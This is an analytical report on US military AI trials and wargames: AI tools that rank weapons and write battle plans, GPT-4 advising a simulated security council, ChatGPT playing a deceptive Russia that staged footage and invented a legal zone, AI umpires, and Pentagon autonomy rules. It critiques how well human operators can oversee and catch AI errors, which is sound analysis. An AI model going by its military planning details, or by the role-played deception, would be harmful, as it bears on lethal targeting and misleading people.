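DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes the second trial from the operators' side. When an order to attack a target appeared on the screen, the software listed and ranked the weapons within reach, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose among them. A single option could combine weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. The list also included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyberattacks, which most of the operators had never had to use.

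Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the battle management team, said that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster than people. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team, said that software had produced 10 plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) described this as a 400-fold advantage. The arithmetic is right, since the software was 120 times faster and produced 3.3 times as many plans. But the multiplier for the same trial can evidently be 16, 120 or 400, depending on what is counted, and all three figures measure how fast the software wrote plans and leave out the time needed to check them.

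Checking the plans takes longer than producing them. At 6,000 plans an hour, a battle manager has 0.6 seconds for each, and spending ten seconds on each would take nearly 17 hours. In practice, the battle manager reads the top few plans on each list and trusts the ranking for the rest. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the Air Force is learning to distinguish two arrangements. A person "in the loop" helps to create the options, while a person "on the loop" receives options that the computer has already sorted and makes the final decision. A battle manager who receives 300 plans for each target is on the loop, even if nobody intended that arrangement.

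The Air Force said that the software's error rate was about the same as the human one. For one company's tool, about 70% of recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Suppose an operator goes down such a list and takes the first plan that looks sound. Let v be the share of plans that are valid and c the share of faulty plans that the operator catches. If the operator never rejects a good plan, and the faults are independent, the share of chosen plans that are faulty is

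(1 − v)(1 − c) / [(1 − v)(1 − c) + v].

With v = 0.7 and an invented catch rate of 60%, about 15% of the chosen plans would be faulty. With v = 0.9, the figure falls to about 4%. The formula does not include the length of the list, so an operator with 300 plans would make practically the same share of mistakes as one with ten.

Software faults are rarely independent, which makes a long list of options even less reassuring. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when its sensor could not detect the target well. A program that ignores clouds will do so in every plan, so the operator may have dozens of options that differ in their aircraft and timing but share the same mistake. Claude described the errors as subtle, which makes them hard to catch without expert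 knowledge of the weapon. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, also saw tools give inaccurate results or fail to recognise a message.

The trial's figures do not support the conclusion in RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025), an opinion article by a former officer, that the machines were "precisely fast". If people and software make errors at the same rate and the software produces 30 times as many plans, it also produces 30 times as many bad ones. The bad plans matter only if they reach someone who might approve them, so the useful figure would be the share of the operator's chosen plans that were faulty, which the Air Force has not reported for this trial.

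### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

The third trial gave the clearest comparison of quality. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that six companies and one military team built tools for operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The tools had to turn a chosen attack into a complete plan, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Other problems included moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy vessel. The best tool's plans were "viable" and "tactically valid" 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human plans.

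The Air Force judged the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Neither that article nor Henley's gives the number of plans or the judging criteria, or indicates that the judges did not know which plans came from software. This leaves room for bias, since the Air Force had also designed the programme. Bias alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, but a figure as precise as 97% needs more support.

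It is also the highest score among seven tools. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that each tool produced a valid plan 85% of the time and the judges scored 30 plans from each. The highest of the seven scores would average about 93% by luck alone. To find out how the winning tool would do next time, a buyer should test it again on new problems.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense why the people did badly. They had an hour to solve problems that spanned several services, although most of them knew only air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand, including tables of missiles and jammers, and under pressure the operators forgot or misremembered what they had read. The organisers wanted the operators to feel stressed. The company with the best tool had cleaned every spreadsheet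 and rewritten the narrative documents so that its software could use them.

These conditions were unfair to the operators as a test of planning, but they resemble the first days of a war. They also suggest a problem with oversight that the score does not measure. An airman who does not know what the jammers can do, and so cannot write a valid plan for an electronic attack, will probably struggle to notice when the software gets a jammer wrong. The operators' weakness as planners is therefore a reason both to use the software and to doubt that they can catch its mistakes. In the second trial, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons, which he saw as an argument for the tools.

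The two scores describe people and software working apart. What the team would achieve depends on how the operator treats the software's plans. Suppose the operator wrongly rejects 10% of the valid plans, catches 30% of the faulty ones, and replaces every rejected plan with one that has a 48% chance of being valid. The team's share of valid plans is then

0.97 × 0.9 + (0.97 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 0.3) × 0.48 ≈ 0.92.

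That is worse than leaving the software alone. But this result supports removing the operator only if 97% of the software's plans are still valid in combat. If jamming or missing data cut that share to 60%, the same operator would raise the team's share to only about 63%, while one who caught 80% of the faulty plans would raise it to 72%. An operator contributes most when the software performs poorly, and the published results come from exercises in which it had clean data.

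For example, the third trial could have shown whether developers had solved the weather problem that caused the best-known error of the second, but the simulation could not fully include weather. Staff instead announced its effects by hand, such as by declaring that an airfield had closed. A closed airfield tests whether a plan can change, but not whether the software accounts for clouds blocking an infrared sensor. Ohlund said that weather was not a primary focus.

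The organisers also watched for "hallucinations", the false or irrelevant output that language models sometimes produce, and saw none. That is encouraging, though a plan can fail without containing invented facts. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a unit can carry out. If each step had an independent 97% chance of being right and nobody corrected mistakes, all 13 would be right only about 67% of the time.

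### Chaining the tools together in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of the steps in a larger trial called MASH. One tool worked out what could be done about a target, a second matched weapons to it, and a third built the plan. Each tool could come from a different company, because the Air Force Research Laboratory had written an "orchestrator", a program that passes data between the tools. Space Force members were among the operators for the first time, and four allied countries sent observers.

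A chain of tools like this can make it hard to see where an error began. If the first tool mistakes a hospital ship for a supply ship, the second may still choose a suitable weapon and the third a suitable route. An operator who checks only the finished plan will find nothing wrong with the fuel or timing, and could miss the mistake. All the tools also shared one screen layout, whichever company had written them. This makes the system easier to learn, but an operator may not notice when the underlying software changes and starts making different mistakes.

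Captain Adam Sochia says in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they finished five or six. His team had also had a week's practice. The organisers asked operators to act as expert evaluators of the tools, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This is a good way to improve software quickly but a poor way to learn how people treat a tool on a normal shift, because people assigned to find faults will look for them. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that early trends showed much faster decisions, but that the analysis was still under way.

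Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a crew led by a member of the Space Force. Henley reports in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* that the rules of engagement changed during play, and that new software showed operators and companies how each run compared with the one before. A photograph in the article shows researchers analysing data on the operators' workload, but Henley gives no figures for workload or for valid plans. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part, said that a well-designed team can free an operator's mental resources. Ohlund wants future trials to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would make it much harder for judges to decide whether a plan is "tactically valid".

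### Two National Security Councils

Plans at this level are for wars that others have decided to fight. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game about those earlier decisions. George Mason University's National Security Institute and Mercatus Center hosted the game in December 2023, adapting a scenario from Stanford's Hoover Institution.

Nine people, many of them former officials, played a committee of deputies who advise the US president's most senior security officials. GPT-4, with no special training, played the same nine roles in a separate game. Institute staff played China and responded to each committee separately. Both games assumed that the president adopted whatever the committee recommended.

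| Turn | China's pressure | Human committee | AI committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surrounds a disabled US destroyer and fires at a helicopter sent to help | Reach the ship, using lethal force if necessary | Fire only in defence; open high-level talks |
| 2 | Blocks trade routes to Tokyo and Manila; jams signals; attacks Taiwan's networks | Threaten to escort merchant ships; disable the jamming with a covert cyberattack | Help defend Taiwan's networks; impose sanctions on Chinese commanders |
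| 3 | Stops electronics exports to the US; masses troops near the Taiwanese islands of Kinmen and Matsu | Impose sweeping sanctions; begin escorts; defend Taiwan's main island but not the two small ones | Prepare a rapid military response near the islands; step up diplomacy |

The game against the human committee ended with China pulling back its troops and reopening contact with American defence officials. Against the AI committee, China invaded Kinmen and Matsu and kept up its blockade in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan.

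After talking to the players, Jaffer and Jones concluded that the China team had thought the human committee was more willing to fight than GPT-4. GPT-4 took a firmer line in the last turn, but the China team had already formed its view. The former officials also drew on knowledge that the model did not use. They remembered how the US Navy escorted tankers in the Persian Gulf in the 1980s, and they judged that the small islands could not be defended.

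GPT-4 chose the less provocative option almost every time, but its game still ended in an invasion. A measure that counted only American moves would have rated the AI committee as the safer one, which suggests that a low escalation score does not prove that advice is safe.

However, each committee played only one game. Americans played China, and may have reacted as Americans would. They were not fully separated from the human committee's game or its conversations, so they may have judged its resolve partly by things a foreign government would never hear. The human committee also took risks. After somebody had already disabled an American satellite, it told China that an attack on one would be an act of war. If another China team had challenged this threat, the firm policy could have ended in disaster.

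The game adds to the evidence that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its setting. GPT-4 had escalated against copies of itself in Rivera and colleagues' simulations, but in this game, where it advised the United States against human opponents, it kept seeking talks. The human players suspected that safety training had made it cautious. Jaffer and Jones list the prompts and the lack of information about each deputy's background as other possible causes, but cannot say which mattered.

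The model often left questions unanswered. In the first turn it ranked the goals of only four of the nine deputies, and in the second it ranked none. The staff chose not to ask again, to keep the game realistic, and in the third turn they forgot to ask at all. The game therefore came closer to comparing nine people with one model writing lists than to comparing two committees.

GPT-4's lists were still useful because they included evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human committee had considered. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if a member of staff or an AI had raised them during the game.

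### ChatGPT as Russia

In November 2025 the National Security Institute had an AI play the adversary in a wargame, to test the model rather than the human players. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia run by ChatGPT 4.0. The model made all of Russia's decisions, whereas tools such as the Air Force's WarMatrix help to run a wargame.

The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, with a naval escort, anchored near Svalbard in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights. In each turn, the attachés had 30 minutes to agree on a response by majority, and countries could act alone if the group failed to agree. The model received the same information and had to produce a single Russian decision. A gamemaster checked its moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

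The institute wrote a long prompt to constrain the model. It gave numerical weights to Russian institutions, with the largest for Putin's regime, and told the model to weigh their interests against its strategic goals. It also subtracted a penalty for escalation, which was the average of three risks: retaliation by NATO, disapproval from China and instability at home. NATO's moves could shift the weights slightly; an attack, for example, added 0.1 to the defence ministry's.

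Averaging the three risks can understate a single severe one. Suppose the risks run from 0 to 1, and a move carries a 0.9 risk of NATO retaliation but only 0.1 for each of the others. Its penalty is about 0.37, lower than the penalty for a move with three risks of 0.4. A government would probably worry more about the near-certain retaliation. A penalty equal to the highest of the three risks would reflect that better.

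During the game, the model kept up pressure without open fighting. It declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform and sent underwater drones to look for weak points in seabed cables. When Norway tried to board and inspect the platform, Russia blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, stopped Arctic crude oil exports and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. It also ordered deniable underwater operations.

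After this response, some attachés wanted to keep pressing, while others urged restraint because they feared losing the argument in public. They had also argued over how to answer the safety zone, which had no real legal basis but sounded plausible. Several said that the speed of the model's replies kept them under pressure. Part of that pressure came from the format, because each turn represented at least several hours of the crisis, and a human government would have had that time too.

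The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found the mixture of legal claims, deniable operations and limited military moves realistic. They were less convinced by the model's style of play. It never made a nuclear threat, tried to shock anyone or sent a personal message from one leader to another. One specialist said it was logical and measured, qualities not always associated with the Kremlin. The Russia it played also had no corruption, broken equipment or confused orders. Some players thought the model would have applied the same pressure whatever NATO did.

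The institute attributes the caution partly to its escalation penalty and partly to the tendency of language models to give reasonable, consensus-style answers. It did not run the game without the penalty, so it cannot separate the two effects. GPT-4 was also cautious in the Taiwan game, which had no escalation penalty. This makes the second explanation more plausible, although the two games used different versions of the model in different roles.

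The gamemaster missed some of the model's errors. The model offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. It also based the safety zone on a 1974 maritime safety treaty, but the Latvian attaché pointed out during play that the treaty does not provide for such zones. A real Russian government might make a false legal claim on purpose, so the attachés could not tell whether this was a deliberate bluff or a model's mistake. The model's short explanations did not help, because they described what a move would achieve but not why the model had chosen it over the alternatives.

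The institute concedes that nobody can easily check whether the AI behaved as Russia would. The specialists' approval is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model learned from published writing on Russia and they know much of the same writing. If the model's portrayal of Russia matches that writing, it will look familiar to them even where the writing is wrong. The specialists could review records of several games, some with a human Russia team and some with the model, without knowing which was which. This would at least show whether the model plays the part as well as people do.

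### What the exercises measured

| Exercise | What the published results measure | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| DASH and MASH | Speed, number of plans and, in some trials, the share that were valid | How often operators approved bad plans or rejected good ones |
| Taiwan game | The choices of each committee and China's response | Whether people choose better with an AI's advice |
| Arctic game | Players' and specialists' opinions of the AI's realism | How a human Russia team would have played against the same attachés |

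As with the labels in the blockade example, the share of faulty plans an operator rejects means little without the share of sound ones. Suppose one officer rejects 80% of faulty plans and 40% of sound ones, while another rejects 60% and 10%. The first looks more vigilant. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, separates the ability to tell good from bad from the general inclination to say no. Its usual measure is

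d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of faulty plans rejected, F is the share of sound plans rejected, and z converts each share to a position on the standard normal curve. The first officer's d′ is about 1.09 and the second's about 1.53, so the second is better at telling them apart. The first may still be the better choice if a single bad plan could start a war. A warning to "be careful" may only make an officer reject more of everything, whereas a display that shows cloud cover beside the chosen sensor should raise d′ itself.

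Participants' trust in the software can't replace these figures. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third DASH, was sceptical at first but told Henley that she came to trust the software more when some of its plans turned out to be "about 80% solutions". That was sensible when she had time to correct the plans, but the same trust would be dangerous if she had only ten seconds. An article in The War Zone describes the opposite reaction in earlier tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, when a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced that it would endanger him. Neither account shows whether the person's trust matched the system's reliability.

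None of the published results cover fatigue. Runs in the second DASH lasted 45 minutes, and turns in the Taiwan game lasted about 40. The Human Performance Wing's workload data may show how hard an operator was working in such a run, but the difficulty in the sixth hour of a quiet watch is staying alert with little to do. To test for fatigue, a trial could give one crew a faulty plan early in its shift and another crew the same plan late in its shift.

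In the Arctic game, the attachés faced a deceptive AI that staged footage and invented a legal zone, but no published account of DASH mentions an enemy who tried to deceive the software. Such an enemy might send a false radar track or imitate a friendly signal, and the tool would then quickly build a consistent plan around it. Ranking the plans by the commander's intent would not help, because they would all rest on the same false information.

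The organisers of DASH do not report giving operators a deliberately faulty aid either. Kahn and colleagues did this with West Point cadets, but only for pictures of aircraft. Collecting enough faults in a battle simulation would take time. If a one-hour run contains 20 problems and the organisers plant a fault in 10% of them, each run yields two faults, so collecting 50 takes 25 hours. Planting faults in half the problems would cut this to five hours, but the operators would soon learn to distrust everything, and their catch rate would be a poor guide to how often they catch faults in a tool that is usually right.

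Jaffer and Jones suggest a game between two human committees, only one of which has an AI assistant. Both committees could face the same scripted opponent, as in CSIS's games. The organisers could also put a few errors into the assistant's advice, such as the claim that a treaty creates a zone it does not provide for. The Latvian attaché caught that error when it came from an adversary, but these exercises did not test whether he would have caught it in a briefing from his own side's software.

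## AI tools that run the wargame, 2025–2026

In the DASH trials and the Arctic game, people worked with an AI or played against one. Since 2025, research centres and armed services have also used AI to run the games. Software now turns players' orders into simulations, plays roles that have no human player, helps decide the result of each move and sorts the records afterwards. This makes games much easier to repeat, which matters because most exercises on AI and escalation were run too few times to show how often any outcome occurs. But a fault in the software can affect every run without any player noticing.

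### From a typed order to a simulated battle

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), the Navy's university affiliated research centre, calls its system generative wargaming, or GenWar. A language model sits between the players and AFSIM, a government-owned simulation that calculates battles from the physics of sensors, vehicles and weapons. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* explains that without the model, an analyst has to write down how the forces would behave, code this into AFSIM and study the output. Setting up one scenario often takes a team of specialists a month or more, according to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025). Kelly Diaz, who manages the GenWar programme, still could not do anything with AFSIM after a week of training.

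APL does not name a sponsor for the system in its announcements. Parts of the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence community have asked for versions that run on classified networks.

In a prototype pictured in AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, the Blue team has to choose five assets for a mission. It types a request for advice in ordinary English, and the language model returns several options. Blue then confirms its orders. Kevin Mather, who heads APL's GenWar Lab, explained in Air Force Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025) that the model writes the orders into a database and that code inside the simulation reads and executes them. AFSIM calculates the result, which appears in the chat window within about a minute. If an expert objects that a move was unrealistic, the players can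 go back a turn and try another. A digital log lets analysts trace the decisions later.

The language model therefore translates orders but does not decide who wins the battle. AFSIM also rejects nonsensical inputs, so the model cannot land 16 aircraft on the moon, an example given by APL's Andrew Mara. It does not catch orders that are physically possible but different from the ones the player gave.

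Mather describes the output as "70% to 80% solutions" that help people learn faster. He does not present it as a substitute for a full simulation study, which is far more detailed and can take up to a year.

### AI players and AI umpires

Johns Hopkins APL has a second tool, GenWar TTX, for tabletop exercises in which language models act as advisers and enemy leaders. The laboratory expects it to run hundreds of games in days. APL's Strategic AI Gaming Engine (SAGE), which entered testing in August 2025, can simulate a National Security Council meeting in which some or all of the members are chatbots. It can also play the umpire, the agencies that carry out a decision and the foreign governments that respond.

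James Miller of APL acknowledged at a wargaming conference that SAGE "loves to go off the rails" when chatbots fill every seat, but argued that even the crazier outcomes can give people something to think about. This is a sound use of the tool, because if one run in 500 contains a strange but plausible route to war, people can examine that route regardless of how often it would really occur. The share of runs that end in war is much weaker evidence, because how often models escalate depends heavily on the model and the goals it is given.

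Mather told AFCEA that it is hard to know how well a model can replicate an adversary, and slightly easier to know how well it can replicate the Americans who usually play the adversary. Even if a model played exactly like an American Red team, that would not show that it plays like China, because Americans may play China badly.

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested how consistently AI umpires rule. The games came from Epstein's own organisation, the Long Game Project, and used scripted players. They dealt with the aftermath of a break-in by AI agents at the software platform Hugging Face. The games were not military, but the umpire's job was similar to that in a military wargame. A player proposed an action and stated its chance of success, the umpire turned this into a difficulty, and a 20-sided die decided the result.

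Epstein kept the original die rolls for 378 actions and had different umpires rule on the actions again. For example, a player gives an action a 60% chance and the die shows 10. The written rules set a difficulty of 9 and add 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses the numbers itself, it sets the difficulty at 12 and adds nothing to the roll, so the action fails.

| Umpire's freedom | Outcomes Claude Opus 5 changed on ruling again | Outcomes Gemini 3.1 Pro changed on ruling again |
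|---|---|---|
| Starts from the written rules and may adjust them | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Sets the difficulty itself | 15.9% | 13.5% |

Someone who checks the umpire only by the overall success rate can miss these changes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the written rules had produced, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures.

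One of the project's published findings rested on just 15 rulings. If each ruling had an independent 15% chance of changing the next time, the chance that at least one would change is

1 − 0.85^15 ≈ 0.91.

The finding depends on 15 of the game's hundreds of rulings. Not every change to those 15 would overturn it, but readers who know how few rulings it depends on will treat it with more caution. The experiment measured the consistency of rulings, not their accuracy, and a flawed written rule gives the same bad ruling every time. Epstein did not test human umpires, who may be no more consistent than the models.

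### WarMatrix and the GE 26 game

The US Air Force wants software to take over much of the work of wargaming. In a November 2025 request to industry, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI*, it called for "a fully digitized and scientific approach". It wanted simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time, according to C4ISRNET's *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (2026), which is fast enough to simulate a day of war in less than nine seconds.

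The U.S. Air Force's WarMatrix system links existing databases and simulations, including AFSIM, with AI tools for planning and analysis. According to the briefing slides in *WarMatrix*, the system has data on 22,000 platforms, such as ships and aircraft. Players can state their intentions in ordinary language, and the software checks whether their plans are physically feasible. AFSIM then determines the outcome of every engagement.

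WarMatrix had its first operational use in GE 26, a two-week game that ended on 27 March 2026. The Air Force's futures office ran the game at a contractor, Systems Planning and Analysis, in Alexandria, Virginia. More than 150 people, including allied planners, completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026). If WarMatrix could simulate a day in seconds, a pace of a few moves a week suggests that planning and discussion took most of the time.

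The Air Force reports that GE 26 gave its leaders useful insights into future concepts and forces, but it has not published those insights. According to the published slides, users cut the time needed to develop wargames and operational plans by 70% to 80%. The old process took 12 to 18 months, according to the same slides, so the new one would take about two and a half to five and a half months. But Heckmann (2026) reports that Thomas Lawhead, a senior Air Force strategy official, spoke of six months to a year for developing the two sides of a game. The number of months saved depends on which process the users were comparing with, and faster preparation would not show that the game's conclusions were any better.

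The service also describes the umpire's role in different ways. Its announcement says human judgement is central to adjudication, but according to the trade fair DSEI, Lawhead wants to automate adjudication rather than rely on human controllers. These positions could be compatible if AFSIM decides which missiles hit and people decide what a government does next. A published account of a WarMatrix game would need to show which outcomes the software decided and which people decided, because disputes over missile performance and over a leader's reaction require different evidence.

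The Naval War College had the same problem in Global 21, its largest game ever, which it ran for the commander of the Pacific Fleet. More than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk explain in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that the simulation needed exact positions, speeds and salvo sizes, which the senior commanders in the game would not normally decide. Officers on a "Battle Watch" chose these details within the limits of the commanders' orders. Analysts then had to work out which decisions came from the commanders and which from the watch, to avoid blaming an admiral's plan for a loss caused by a junior officer's choice of course.

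The college also warns that designers may start to shape a game around the software, for instance by setting the length of a turn to suit a model's running time. For analysis, it tried MAGE, a set of AI agents that the Air Force Wargaming Institute built and that is also part of WarMatrix. The analysts kept MAGE's findings apart from their own and compared the two. Reading MAGE's summary first would have made it harder for them to notice what it left out. They concluded that such tools were improving but could not yet handle the complexity of wargame data.

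### The Mindgame tournament

Marine Corps University's "Mindgame" tournament is a contest with a clear score. Military personnel, defence civilians, contractors and allies play against an AI from the company Strategy Robot. The tournament was due to open on 1 December 2026 and run until 1 April 2027. The Marine Corps says the AI is "not a scripted computer opponent" and adapts as the game unfolds (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*). The AI uses game theory to generate and compare courses of action. A language model will help players review their games afterwards.

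Fight Club has two scenarios, a battle between carrier groups and an attack with drone swarms. MeriTalk's *Marine Corps' New 'Fight Club' Pits Humans Against AI* (2026) reports that players must complete at least five games in each, and that their score is the average of their best five. This encourages practice but makes the standings a poor measure of whether people can beat the AI. If a player's scores are normally distributed around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the expected average of the best five is 50 after five games and about 62 after 20, even if the player has not improved. To compare people with the AI, the university would have to publish every game.

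An AI built to win may also be a poor imitation of a real adversary. Compton and colleagues warned in 2025 that players facing an algorithm may concentrate on how to "beat the machine" and learn the wrong lessons about war. Mindgame's players will face the same opponent many times in the same two scenarios. The university could have the leading players try the same methods against people to see whether they have learned tactics or just how the software tends to play.

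### Precise answers from uncertain assumptions

The strongest argument for these tools is that they make it practical to repeat a game many times. A comparison that needs 400 games could use up eight years of the Pentagon's Wargaming Incentive Fund, while APL expects to run hundreds in days. An analyst could change one assumption and replay the same war, as RAND hoped to do with Sam and Ivan in the 1980s.

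Compton and colleagues object that the extra precision is often false. Any model of a future war needs assumptions about untested weapons and enemy behaviour. Programmers may bury these assumptions deep in the code. Small errors also add up across thousands of vehicles and several days of fighting.

In an invented example, twenty missiles attack a carrier that can survive two hits. If its defences stop each missile independently with a probability of 90%, the carrier survives 68% of the time. At 80%, it survives only 21% of the time. An analyst who assumed 90% and ran the simulation 1,000 times would get a result of about 68%, with a margin of error of only three percentage points. That margin accounts for random variation between runs but not for the possibility that the defences are worse than the analyst assumed, which matters far more.

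Because the runs are easy to repeat, the analyst can also fight the battle with interception rates of 70%, 80% and 90% and report all the results. If the game's conclusion changes with whether the carrier survives, the finding is that the conclusion depends on the defences. This works only for assumptions that someone has thought to vary. A mistaken assumption about when an enemy commander would retreat may stay fixed in every run because nobody remembers that it is there.

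Compton and colleagues would use simulations in a more limited way. Experts can simulate likely engagements before the game and agree on tables of probable outcomes. Umpires then consult the tables during play and can still explain and defend their rulings. Simulations are also good for working out which sensors can detect which forces, since that depends largely on physics.

### An order that changes in translation

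GenWar has to convert what players type into settings in a simulation. De Alba, de Lannoy Kobayashi and Cabello measured the accuracy of this step in a different system, which simulates scenes in space. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, got about 70% of the settings right. Current models should do much better, but APL's descriptions of GenWar don't include an error rate.

Suppose a centre uses such a system to test whether an AI adviser makes commanders escalate. It runs 200 crisis games with the adviser and 200 without. In every game, Blue wants its destroyers to fire only if Red fires first. The correct setting is "weapons hold", which permits fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. A looser setting, "weapons tight", lets the ships fire at anything they have identified as hostile.

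Players without the adviser type "hold fire unless they shoot first", and the language model always translates this correctly. The adviser drafts a more formal order with the same meaning, "maintain a defensive posture and engage only if engaged", but in 20% of games the model translates it as "weapons tight". A destroyer then sinks a Red patrol boat that has not fired. AFSIM accepts the order because a destroyer can easily sink a patrol boat. The chat window reports that Blue has destroyed a hostile vessel, and the players assume that the boat fired first.

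If 10% of games escalate with the correct setting and 60% with the wrong one, the rate in the games with the adviser is

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20.

The adviser appears to double the rate of escalation, from 10% to 20%, even though Blue's players wanted the same thing in both groups. With 200 games in each group, this false finding would probably be statistically significant, and running more games would only make the centre more confident in it.

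Showing players the settings before each run would catch many of these errors. A simple program could turn each stored setting into a sentence, such as "your ships will fire at any vessel identified as hostile". The language model should not write that sentence from the original order, because the sentence might match what the player meant even when the stored setting is wrong. The prototype already asks Blue to confirm its orders, but this helps only if Blue sees what AFSIM will execute.

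The centre should also have someone compare a random sample of typed orders with the logged settings, without knowing how the games ended. If 20% of the adviser's orders are wrong, a sample of 20 has about a 99% chance of including at least one error. If only 2% are wrong, that chance falls to 33%, and the centre would need to check 149 orders to raise it to 95%. It should sample the two groups separately, since errors are more likely to create a false difference between the groups if they affect one more than the other.

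Replaying a game from its log would not reveal the mistake, because AFSIM would receive the same wrong setting again. Translating the original sentence several times would expose an intermittent error, but not one that the model makes every time. To find consistent errors, the centre needs test orders, phrased in many ways, for which experts have already agreed on the right settings. Once it finds an error, it can correct the setting and replay the affected games to see whether the adviser's effect disappears.

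These checks matter most when chatbots play every role. A human captain might object to a report that the destroyer fired when it was supposed to hold its fire, but a chatbot playing Blue may accept the report and plan its next move.

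## What the Pentagon did with the findings, 2012–2026

Wargames and risk assessments can make military AI safer only if someone with authority over weapons, training or purchases acts on the results. It is hard to show that this has happened. The clearest case of the Pentagon crediting wargames with changing an AI rule dates from April 2026. Under the new rule, AI is expected to play a larger role in choosing targets.

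### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department revised it in January 2023. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon much as RAND's Laird did, as one that selects and attacks targets on its own once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

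Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve each shot an autonomous weapon fires. The phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the revision. A commander may exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

Several of the detailed requirements bear on failures from the accidents, exercises and examples in earlier sections.

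| Requirement | Failure it bears on |
|---|---|
| The interface shows which actions the operator must take and which the system will take | Mode confusion, as when an officer thinks armed boats will ask before they fire |
| The system gives clear feedback on its status | The query unit on the Vincennes, which its operator left set near an Iranian airfield |
| The services certify operators' training and review it periodically | Patriot crews whom the Army had trained to trust the software |
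| Testers use realistic conditions and an enemy who adapts | Harmless drone swarms that teach a ship's software to ignore armed ones |
| A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area breaks off or asks the operator | Boats that act on an old approval after losing contact |

The directive is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The possible causes it lists include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, jamming and decoys. Its goal is an acceptable level of risk, because a weapon could be completely safe only if it never fired, which would make it useless.

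Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it, unless it belongs to an exempt category. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

### What the directive leaves out

One exemption from the senior review covers weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at objects such as missiles and an operator can stop them. The exemption is reasonable, because no crew could approve each shot against twenty incoming missiles. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on testing, training and interfaces. But some of the best-documented accidents involved weapons of this kind. The Patriot batteries of 2003 would probably have qualified for the exemption, and so would the warships' missile defences that players in RAND's wargame switched to full autonomy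 off the Senkakus.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't cover programs that write battle plans at a headquarters, like those in the DASH trials. The boundary is unclear because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that suggest or rank targets, but a separate computer can do the same job. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued in 2026 for tighter definitions, partly because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

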